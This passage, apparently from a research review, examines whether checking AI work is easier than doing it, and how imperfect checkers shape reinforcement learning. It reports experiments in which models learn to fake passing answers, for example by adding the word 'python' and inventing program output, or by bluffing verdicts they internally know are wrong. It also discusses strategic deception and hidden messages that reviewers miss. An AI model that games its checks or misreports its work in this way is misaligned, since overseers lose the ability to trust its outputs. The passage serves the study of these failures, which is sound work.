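Wentworth answers that clients who outsource work can buy any property they can easily check, so the important properties they can't check become the bottleneck. For advanced AI, he thinks a single such property could be enough to block the outsourcing of alignment work if people's survival depended on that property. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" matches ours in unfamiliar situations.

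A critic in the thread accused Wentworth of moving between a modest claim, that some properties are hard to check, and a bold one, that most important properties are. Wentworth said he needed only the modest claim, though he was willing to defend the version about bottlenecks. The critic answered that strategic deception takes many forms, some of which developers can detect. Developers learn something from each detected case about how often their training produces deception, and they can change the training or stop. That helps if the forms they miss become rarer along with the forms they catch. If the change removes only the detectable forms, developers see fewer cases and learn nothing about the rest.

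The same critic disputed Wentworth's description of Christiano's view, saying that Christiano does not think checking is generally easy and that he treats hiring as difficult because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at a job.

### Flaws that nobody reports

Christiano relies on somebody, perhaps an AI system, to report hidden flaws. One reader of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* asked where this process ends. Developers can fix each problem an AI reports and ask again until it reports none, but that doesn't establish that the program does exactly what it should.

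Complexity theory puts questions of this kind in the class co-NP, where every "no" has a certificate but a "yes" may have none. A working attack, for example, is a certificate that a program is not secure. Another reader gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Pointing out the message proves that it exists, but if there is no message, that is still hard to confirm even with the whole plan in hand.

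Repeated searches can still build confidence if reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. Suppose that half of all programs have a serious flaw and that a reviewer finds it 30% of the time. After one clean report, the chance that the program is flawed falls only from 50% to 41%. After clean reports from ten independent reviewers, it is about 3%. But if the producer chose a flaw that reviewers of this kind always miss, ten clean reports leave the chance at 50%. Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers trained in the same way may well miss the same flaws.

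Reviewers also have to learn which flaws to look for, and that can take far more work than a single check. In an argument with Christiano about encryption, a critic guessed that designing the AES cipher took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into discovering the attacks a good cipher must resist. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is easier than inventing it.

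Christiano asked for an example of a flaw that stays hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that a lack of examples is weak evidence against such flaws, because undetected failures leave no record. If such flaws were common, people would mostly not notice them, and even a flaw that somebody displayed would be hard to recognise as a counterexample. Suppose an engineer has met 20 such flaws and had a 1% chance of noticing each. She would have had an 82% chance of noticing none. An engineer who had never met one would also have noticed none, so noticing none barely favours the view that such flaws don't exist.

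Christiano disagreed about how much evidence is available. Difficulty comes in degrees, so anyone can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. If hundred-hour flaws were common, ten-hour flaws should turn up too. People can also try to build hard examples, though for delegation it matters whether a slightly superhuman AI could find them, not just whether they exist. And in some fields the truth eventually becomes known. If Alice claims that a program has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the program.

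Some errors take years to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* with 45 years in engineering listed products whose faults appeared only after large investments, among them zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. He was answering someone who had argued that most useful research tasks, such as writing code or proofs, give quick feedback. Training that relies on quick judgments has usually finished by the time such faults appear, so the errors have already been rewarded as successes.

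### What the two sides disagree about

Given these replies, whether checking is easier "in general" matters less than two narrower disagreements. The first is whether people can recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Mathematicians accepted Heawood's objection to Kempe's proof, and a working attack convinces even people who don't understand it. Christiano looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose competitors write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could understand the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. These entries were probably easier to explain than the worst real cases, because judges are unlikely to reward a trick they can't follow.

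Wentworth pointed to jury trials as evidence on the other side. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests to him that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a real hole in another's case. A reader answered that juries may also misunderstand the legal standard or ignore it, and that one would have to compare verdicts with the arguments the jurors heard before blaming their judgement. No one in the thread had such data. Still, the example illustrates the kind of work in which pointing out a flaw helps least. If a critic says that the essay on the town's two hospitals underestimates ambulance times, and its author denies it, the reader has to investigate ambulance times, because the criticism, unlike an attack on a program, is one more claim that needs checking.

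The sides also disagree about whether enough useful work remains after the checker has refused everything unclear. Many websites already restrict what users can submit, because harmful HTML, the language of web pages, is hard to tell from harmless HTML. They make users write in a simpler format that can't express most of the harmful things. This loses little, because comments and articles rarely need the full language. Large software projects and original research may have no simpler format that keeps their value. If so, their clients would have to refuse good work along with the bad.

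Refusal helps training only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. If one attempt in ten is correct and one in four is a wrong answer that a lenient checker accepts, the faking ratio is 0.4. A strict checker accepts only a twentieth of the correct answers, so it takes 200 attempts to get a correct answer that passes. If it also accepts only one in 500 of the wrong answers that the lenient checker accepted, an accepted error takes 2,000 attempts and the ratio rises to 10. If it instead accepts a twentieth of those wrong answers, the ratio stays at 0.4, and the developers need twenty times as many attempts to reward the same mixture of correct and wrong answers.

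## The view that it depends on the task and can be engineered

Neither side of that argument denies that a Sudoku is easier to check than an advisory essay. Wei starts from this difference between tasks and turns it into a prediction. His "verifier's law" (2025) holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

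1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which answers are good.
2. Speed: checking an answer takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many answers can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the answer as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many answers to the same problem.

He reasons that a neural network learns most when developers can make many updates and each one carries a lot of information. One of his examples that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A program can check that the eleven fit without overlapping and rank every valid attempt by the size of the outer hexagon. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the best ones, works on problems of this kind.

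The essay on the town's two hospitals does not meet the condition of objective truth if residents disagree about how much a shorter ambulance journey is worth. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no checker with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate where people's judgements of an answer irreducibly differ. If 70% of residents would approve an essay, a pass is wrong for the other 30% and a fail is wrong for the 70%.

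Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, lack a continuous reward because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging the results over many questions. That gives developers a graded score for a model, but it doesn't show which of two wrong answers to the same question is better.

The law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and being able to check an answer doesn't make a task solvable. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, separates the effort of reviewing an answer from the effort of specifying what is wanted. Automatic checks reduce the reviewing, but people still have to do the specifying, because knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't reveal what the correct answer is.

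Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a November 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy asks how far an AI system can practise a task, which requires that it can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and be rewarded automatically for each one. The requirement that the system can start again is not on Wei's list, and it excludes tasks such as closing a real hospital. The essay attributes the uneven abilities of language models to differences in how far tasks meet these conditions, with rapid progress in mathematics and code and slower progress in creative and strategic work. A model can still improve at work that nobody can check automatically, but only by imitating people or carrying over skills from other tasks.

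### Preparing the check in advance

Wei sorts tasks into those that are easier to check than to do, those that take about the same work, and those that are harder to check. Sudokus are easier to check, as are the questions in BrowseComp, which may take hundreds of web pages to answer, although a quick search can confirm a proposed answer. Some data-processing programs take about as much work to check as to write, because following someone else's code takes as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay takes more work than writing it, and testing a diet takes more work than coming up with it.

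He also puts a website like Instagram among the tasks that are easier to check than to do, since engineers need years to build it and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A visitor can see that the photos load, but it takes a specialist to find out whether the site stores passwords safely, and the previous section's disputes about hidden flaws apply there.

A task can become easier to check if somebody prepares in advance. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial. With thorough tests, people can check code without reading it. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but it may omit an obscure player who is also a correct answer.

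Preparation saves time because developers do it once and use it many times. Suppose a thorough test suite for the payroll function takes 40 hours to write, and checking one program by hand takes 4 hours. Checking by hand is faster for a single program. For 10,000 programs, the suite still takes 40 hours to write, or about 14 seconds per program, while checking by hand would take 40,000 hours. No such suite exists for the hospital essay, because each essay makes different claims.

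Preparing a check in advance always makes checking quicker, but it doesn't always make faking harder, as with the three-test payroll suite. An answer key can even change the task. It usually contains only the final result, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number passes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) count such an answer as an accepted error if the intended task includes valid reasoning.

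Models can also write the checks. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that builds checks for tasks that come without one. Its checks agreed with the official verdicts more than checks from seven simpler set-ups using the same model did, on all four benchmarks whose official verdicts come from running the solution. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, its checks mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checks more often accepted wrong ones. Rejecting correct solutions is usually less harmful in training, because it withholds reward from good answers without rewarding bad ones.

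### The benchmark record

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. Scores since he wrote the essay on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, are a further test. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later that year, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 97.6% on a corrected problem set.

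OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain the early results, because five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

Progress was also fast on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. No model scored above 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

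The closest comparable series on work that only experts can judge is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and jewellery designs. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index*). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects judged acceptable rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise to the months from October 2025 to July 2026 and gives the later figure as 16.1%.

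| Benchmark | How it is scored | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | program with an answer key | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | automatic scoring of play | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026, standard set-up) |
| Remote Labor Index | three human evaluators | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

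The two automatically scored benchmarks rose much further, as the law predicts. But the freelance projects also require skills that models lack, such as operating design software, so scores might have lagged even with a perfect automatic check. Scores on FrontierMath were only 13% a few months after its launch, and the freelance series may be at an earlier point on a similar curve. The early successes don't fit the law especially well either, because Scale Labs lists sound effects, logos and written reports among them, and none of these has an answer key.

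Scores rose faster in another expert-judged series, OpenAI's GDPval, in which specialists compare a model's work with that of a professional from the same occupation. GPT-4o, released in 2024, won or tied 13.7% of comparisons, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and the top model reached roughly 74% in the benchmark's updated results. GDPval's evaluators judge which piece of work is better, while those in the other series judge whether a client would accept it. This may explain some of the difference in scores, though the tasks differ too. GDPval is still evidence against the idea that models improve quickly only where a program can do the scoring.

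### Benchmarks chosen because they are easy to score

The benchmark record is also a biased sample. Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would be unlikely to become popular. If nearly every benchmark is easy to verify, AI's having solved most of them can't show that verifiability made the difference. Showing that would require comparing them with tasks that are just as hard to do but harder to check.

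Such tasks are rare among benchmarks because they are so expensive to score. Scale Labs says that expert evaluation is slow and expensive enough to make frequent testing difficult. Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need long-term evaluation, such as improving a website's position in search results, so it would also leave out the ten-year forecast and the new diet.

An easily scored benchmark can also overstate a skill. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, which a computer can check by running the attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that models might have seen some of these flaws before, so it made a new version from flaws reported between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and the previous model fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain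 the whole of either drop.

As a forecast, the law is hard to refute. It sets no deadline, and when a task that is easy to check remains unsolved, a defender can say that the task isn't possible to solve. Wei's claim that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions will be solved in the next few years is more testable. The claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability could also be tested, but nobody has measured the verifiability of enough tasks to do so.

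### Errors that a model can aim at

Speed and scale make checking an answer easier but don't affect how hard it is to fake a correct one. The payroll function's three tests meet Wei's conditions of objective truth, speed and scale, but not low noise. They meet all of Karpathy's conditions because they can be used to reward every attempt automatically.

The Center for AI Safety tried to speed up its evaluation with an AI agent that opens each piece of work and judges it as a client would. The researchers set the agent's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that people accepted. When they ran it on two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%.

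The agent therefore wrongly accepted at least 11.65% of GPT-5.5's projects, even if it passed everything that people passed. Measured in attempts, the faking ratio was at most 0.54 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.80 for Opus 4.8. The models hadn't trained against this agent. One of GPT-5.5's submissions used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. Catching this requires opening the 3D file, and the Center for AI Safety says an agent that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

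Only Wei's low-noise condition could exclude such a checker, and he defines low noise by how closely the checker's verdicts correlate with the quality of the answers. That correlation is an average over some set of answers, and training changes which answers the model gives. The average also doesn't show whether the checker's errors are random.

Suppose a checker accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, at random. Correct answers then get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. Statisticians call the difference, 0.6, Youden's J, and it equals one minus the sum of the two error rates. As long as J is positive, correct answers get more reward on average, and no particular wrong answer does better than the others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics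 test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under correct verdicts. The model had no way to identify the questions that rewarded wrong answers. A Llama model, however, collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts.

Now suppose the checker's only error is accepting wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, and 1% of the model's wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.99, which is nearly perfect. But the model can get the full reward of 1 on every task by adding the phrase, without solving anything. Once it always adds the phrase, the checker accepts all of its wrong answers and J falls to 0.

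Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started from a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with the perfect checker led to 85.6% correct answers. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model that learned to write "Certainly" usually still did the sum, while the one that learned to write "python" produced code it couldn't run and then made up the output.

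The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. When it accepted them on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English at first rejected nearly 100% of correct answers, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

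Training doesn't always teach a model to exploit the errors its tests accept. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small model twice on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about 105 different tests per task. The smaller suite inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the share of accepted errors didn't grow over 400 training steps. Zhang concludes that the tests were rewarding mistakes the model already made. Each mistake passed only on its own task, so there was probably no general trick to learn. Zhang claims this only for models of this size and runs of this length.

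Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the effect of a checking error on training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and repeat it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family and most used mathematics. Other work distinguishes a checker's accuracy from its resistance to faking. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that some checkers that classified a fixed set of answers more accurately were easier to exploit during training. *The Verification Horizon*, on rewards for coding agents, rates checks on scalability, faithfulness and robustness, and only the first two have clear counterparts among Wei's conditions.

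The missing condition concerns the wrong answer that a model can most easily get accepted. An average over the model's current answers can't reveal this answer. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, proposes running a search against the checker to find it. Researchers would report the wrong behaviours the search finds and measure the checker's errors before and after training. Robotics researchers had not yet run such a search against a learned checker. The number of attempts the search needs would give an estimate of how much effort it takes to fool the checker, though a model in training might find an easier way.

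## When reinforcement learning settles on faking, a threshold and its test

The simplest prediction is that training reaches whichever policy takes less effort, solving or faking, so a model would learn to fake wherever the faking ratio is below one. Economists studied a similar question about people long before anyone trained language models, because an employer who pays for measured results gets more of whatever raises the measurement.

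### Paying for what gets measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students answers from a statewide test to improve her own rating.

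In their model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The school pays her a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured work. If the measurement is exact, the best rate is

α = v₁ − v₂ · d

Here v₁ and v₂ are the value to the school of an extra hour spent on basic skills and on thinking, and d is how many hours of thinking lessons the teacher drops for each extra hour of basic skills. Suppose v₁ is 10, v₂ is 8 and d is 0.75. An extra hour of basic skills is worth 10 but displaces thinking lessons worth 6, so the school should pay 4 for it. If d reaches 1.25, the school should pay nothing extra.

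Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure. If the client pays a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor shifts his effort to speed, so a fixed wage is best. This result depends on people doing some work without extra pay, and their model assumes that workers enjoy working up to a point. In reinforcement learning, giving every answer the same reward is the counterpart of a fixed wage, and it leaves the AI model with the habits it learned by imitating people.

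An employer can also encourage a task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Sometimes a better scoring rule is enough to encourage honest work, and *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when such a rule exists. In its example, a student with limited hours can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet, and the teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both scores count equally, the student studies, because an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3.

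Combining the scores works because studying raises both, while each way of gaming raises only one. Similarly, a restaurant owner can raise the restaurant's rating on a review site by buying good reviews, or its check-in count by paying people to check in, but improving the restaurant raises both.

No weighting of the scores makes studying the best choice if studying adds only 1 point to each. The student can replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general result based on the least effort, spent in any way, that would produce all the measured effects of one hour of the intended work. If this is less than an hour, the intended work is never the best choice under any scoring rule that doesn't penalize higher measurements. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the measurements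 makes the intended work the best choice.

That quantity is close to a faking ratio calculated for everything the checker looks at together. A second measurement therefore makes faking relatively harder only if the same fake can't satisfy both. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't consider keeping the rule secret a robust alternative, because people can infer it from the decisions it produces. A model in training gets thousands of such decisions, so it could infer the rule too.

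Their student always wants a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who only want a reasonably high chance of passing and may not know exactly how the rule works. These people are closer to a model that gets a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. But the people in all these studies compare their options and pick the best one. Reinforcement learning only makes higher-reward answers more common, which can lead to a different outcome.

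### A sure payment against a likely one

Bottman and Oblomkov, whose models judged whether programs were correct, work out where that process leads. They ran most of their experiments on a logic task, because they could generate as many examples as they needed and check every answer exactly. Each example gives some facts, some if-then rules and a goal, and the model has to decide whether the goal follows. The model can show that the goal follows by writing a proof, or that it doesn't by listing everything that does follow. A program checks that the list is complete and omits the goal. Suppose the facts are A and B, the goal is D, and the rules say that A and B together give C and that E gives D. The complete list is A, B and C, so D doesn't follow.

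The answer "it follows" earns 1 with a valid proof and a smaller amount, b, without one. Bottman and Oblomkov chose to give b for an unproven answer so that this verdict works like the unconfirmable "correct" in the programming task. The answer "it doesn't follow" earns r if the checker accepts the model's list, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of the model's lists that the checker accepts. When the goal doesn't follow, the model can bluff by answering "it follows" and earn b for certain, or make an honest attempt and earn r with probability p.

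Suppose that k of the n answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the others are attempts. The group's expected average is [k·b + (n − k)·p·r] / n. Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives its expected push:

- for a bluff, (n − k)/n · (b − pr)
- for an attempt, k/n · (pr − b)

In every group with both attempts and bluffs, training on average favours the attempts if pr is greater than b, and the bluffs if b is greater than pr. A group with only one kind of answer doesn't affect the choice between them. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict that honesty survives training when pr/b is above 1.

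The test used examples whose proofs are three levels deep, with b = 0.6 and r = 0.831, so r/b is 1.39. The checker accepted 66% of the starting model's lists, so an attempt earned 0.55 on average, less than the 0.6 for a bluff, and pr/b was 0.92. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff gets an expected push of +0.025 and each attempt −0.025. A single group can still favor attempts. If three of the four attempts pass, they earn 0.62 on average, more than the bluffs, but if only two pass, they earn 0.42.

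The researchers then raised p without changing r or b. They first "sharpened" the same model by training it with a reward of 1 for either verdict with a valid certificate and 0 otherwise. The checker now accepted 77% of the model's lists, an attempt earned 0.64 on average, and pr/b was 1.07. They ran three 160-step training runs from each version of the model, changing only the order of the examples.

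They measured honesty on new examples where the goal doesn't follow, as the percentage on which the model said so. The unsharpened model started at 94%, fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40, and ended at 20%, 36% and 47%. The sharpened model started at 97%, never fell below 67%, and ended between 78% and 82%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because sharpening had also made the model more settled on examples where the goal does follow.

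We can express this threshold as a faking ratio. A bluff is accepted on the first try and a correct list takes 1/p tries, so the faking ratio is p, which was 0.66 before sharpening and 0.77 after. Both values are below one, so the simplest prediction is that both models would learn to bluff. But honest work wins if its reward, as a multiple of the reward for a bluff, exceeds the number of tries it takes. The sharpened model stayed honest because an accepted list earned 1.39 times as much reward as a bluff, and a correct list took only 1.3 tries.

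Most checkers can't reward honest work more than faking. The payroll suite, for example, gives the same reward for a correct function as for three stored answers. When the rewards are equal (r = b), the condition for honesty becomes p > 1, which is impossible, so a fake that always passes beats any honest method that sometimes fails. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a similar result for two rewards with equal weight, where GRPO converges to whichever one the model obtains more reliably. The simplest prediction is therefore right when the rewards are equal, if "cheaper" means "more reliable".

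*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a related rule for a checker that makes random errors. It analyses GRPO as competition between groups of similar answers and finds that the sign of Youden's J determines the direction of learning. When J is above zero, the errors mostly slow learning down. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the direction changed at J = 0, as predicted. Bottman and Oblomkov describe their threshold as the same law with a deliberate reward in place of the accidental one, but their p can change during training.

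The threshold also depends on whether the algorithm divides each answer's score by the spread of scores in its group. Many implementations of GRPO do this, following the standard formula given in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, but Bottman and Oblomkov left it out. They calculate that with the division, honesty would survive on one of their models whenever r is slightly above b, even if attempts score lower on average than bluffs. If every attempt in a group passes, the scores differ only by r − b, and dividing by such a small spread turns a small advantage into a large update. They didn't run this version. If r equals b, the division wouldn't help, because no attempt would score higher than a bluff.

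### Examples on which the bluff is right

So far the calculation covers only examples where the unchecked verdict is wrong. Half of the programs in the code task were correct, and on those "correct" is the right answer and "buggy" earns nothing. Training on these programs therefore teaches the model to say "correct". Because the same parameters produce the verdict on every program, the lesson carries over to faulty ones. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a training step makes the model more honest if

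p̃ · r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s · (W_o / W_t) · (c / b)

The weighted success rate p̃ gives most weight to examples on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how unsettled the model is on examples where the bluff is wrong, and W_o measures this on the other examples. An example adds 1/4 if the model gives each verdict half the time and 0 if it always gives the same one. c is the amount lost by giving the wrong verdict on the other examples. The coupling s measures how much of what the model learns from the other examples carries over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

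The researchers measured these terms on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model. The coupling was 0.89, the ratio of the weights was 1.04, and c equals b on code, so κ was 0.92. The threshold at the start of training was therefore 1.92 rather than 1, or about 2.1 using the ordinary success rate p.

As training continues, the model settles on the correct programs, W_o shrinks and κ falls towards zero. A run with pr/b between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore become less honest at first and recover later, if enough attempts survive. On the logic task with proofs two levels deep, runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then returned to between 94% and 98%. The coder's honesty fell much further. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of faulty programs that it called buggy fell from 66% to 26% within ten steps and to zero by step 30, then recovered to only 39% by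 the end of training at step 100.

To test whether the correct programs caused the dip, the researchers trained the coder on faulty programs alone, at the same ratio. It called 92% of new faulty programs buggy at step 10 and all of them at step 20. But it also began to call correct programs buggy, and the share it called correct fell from 80% before training to none by step 30. This was a single run, but both effects were large and the formula predicts them.

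The same coupling limits how much extra reward a developer should give for honest work. If r is very high, what the model learns from faulty programs (to say "buggy") outweighs what it learns from correct ones. The measured couplings put this limit at a ratio of about 2.2 for both the coder and Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. At a ratio of 2, both models judged correct programs about as well at step 100 as before training. At 3, the coder recognised only 45% of correct programs, down from 80%, and Phi-3.5-mini only 52%, down from 74%, though both caught more of the faulty ones.

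For code, the range of safe rewards is therefore narrow. Setting b to zero would remove the reward for bluffing, but also the only reward for saying "correct" about a correct program. The logic task avoids this because both verdicts have certificates, and the sharpening runs, which rewarded only valid certificates, stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

### Getting better before the attempts run out

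Below the threshold, bluffs become more common relative to attempts in the average group, but the checker also rewards the attempts that succeed, so the model improves at writing valid lists. Honesty recovers if p rises enough for pr to exceed b while attempts are still common. If attempts disappear first, the checker has no successful attempts left to reward, and the collapse is permanent.

The logic model with two-level proofs started with p = 0.77. When pr/b started at 0.95, all four runs fell to lows between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. By then p had reached 0.86 or 0.87, which raised pr/b above 1. At a starting ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 every run collapsed.

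To test whether improvement caused the recoveries, a control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery gives an honest verdict the reward r with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the list is valid. The average reward at the start is the same as with the checker, but a better list earns no more than a bad one. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checker runs ended honest, two ended in between and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. If the two rewards had the same effect, all five honest runs would be checker runs about 1.5% of the time.

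A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only the easy examples. Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this by comparing the attempts late in training with the starting model's results on the same examples. The success rate had risen by 12 percentage points, and easier examples explained only about one of those points.

The researchers fitted a mathematical model of the race to other runs and recorded its predictions for the three-level task at pr/b = 0.92 before running it. The model gave each run with the checker a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checker runs recovered, and all three lottery runs ended at 0.2% honest or less. With only three runs, a forecast that probably none will recover is easy to get right. The model also correctly predicted that every checker run would stay more honest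 than every lottery run from step 60 on, which is stronger evidence for it.

The race suggests a training schedule. The researchers trained the two-level model for 100 steps at a generous ratio of 3.0, which raised p to 0.87, and then cut the ratio to 0.95. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas runs that began at 0.95 had all fallen below 50% honesty. When the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery in the generous phase, p stayed at 0.76, and after the cut honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Each schedule was run only once.

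The collapsed models could still tell the examples apart internally, though their answers no longer showed it. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a goal follows. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one goal that follows and one that doesn't, the probe scored the one that follows higher 92% to 99% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were bluffing rather than mistaken. But training had shifted the activations, and with its original cutoff the probe would have labelled most of the goals that don't follow as ones that do.

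### Seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov looked for the threshold in seven conditions. Four used the logic task, with proofs two or three levels deep and with or without sharpening. Two used the code models. The seventh used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a model that could answer or say "I don't know".

Here "I don't know" is the option with a guaranteed reward. A correct number earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong number earned −λ. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so adding λ to every reward doesn't affect training, and it turns these rewards into 1 + λ, λ and 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p(1 + λ) > λ, where p is the probability of being correct. With the model's accuracy of 0.701, the expected rewards are equal at a penalty of λ = 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of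 new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight tries before training. At 0.8 times the break-even penalty, it abstained on 3%.

The table gives the nearest ratio pr/b at which every run with the checker collapsed (at most 20% honest at the end) and the nearest at which every run survived (at least 60% honest). For the maths problems, honesty means answering.

| Task and model | Success rate p before training | Every run collapses (runs) | Every run survives (runs) |
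|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 (2) | 0.95 (4) |
| Logic, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 (1) | 1.07 (2) |
| Logic, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 (3) |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Maths, may abstain | 0.701 | 0.78 (2) | 0.94 (1) |

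No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, and the prediction uses no constant fitted to the results. Models also avoided collapse at ratios slightly below 1 in two conditions, the two-level logic task and the maths problems. On the maths problems, this was again because the model improved. At a ratio of 0.94, answering is worthwhile once accuracy passes 75%, and the model's accuracy rose above that within 40 steps.

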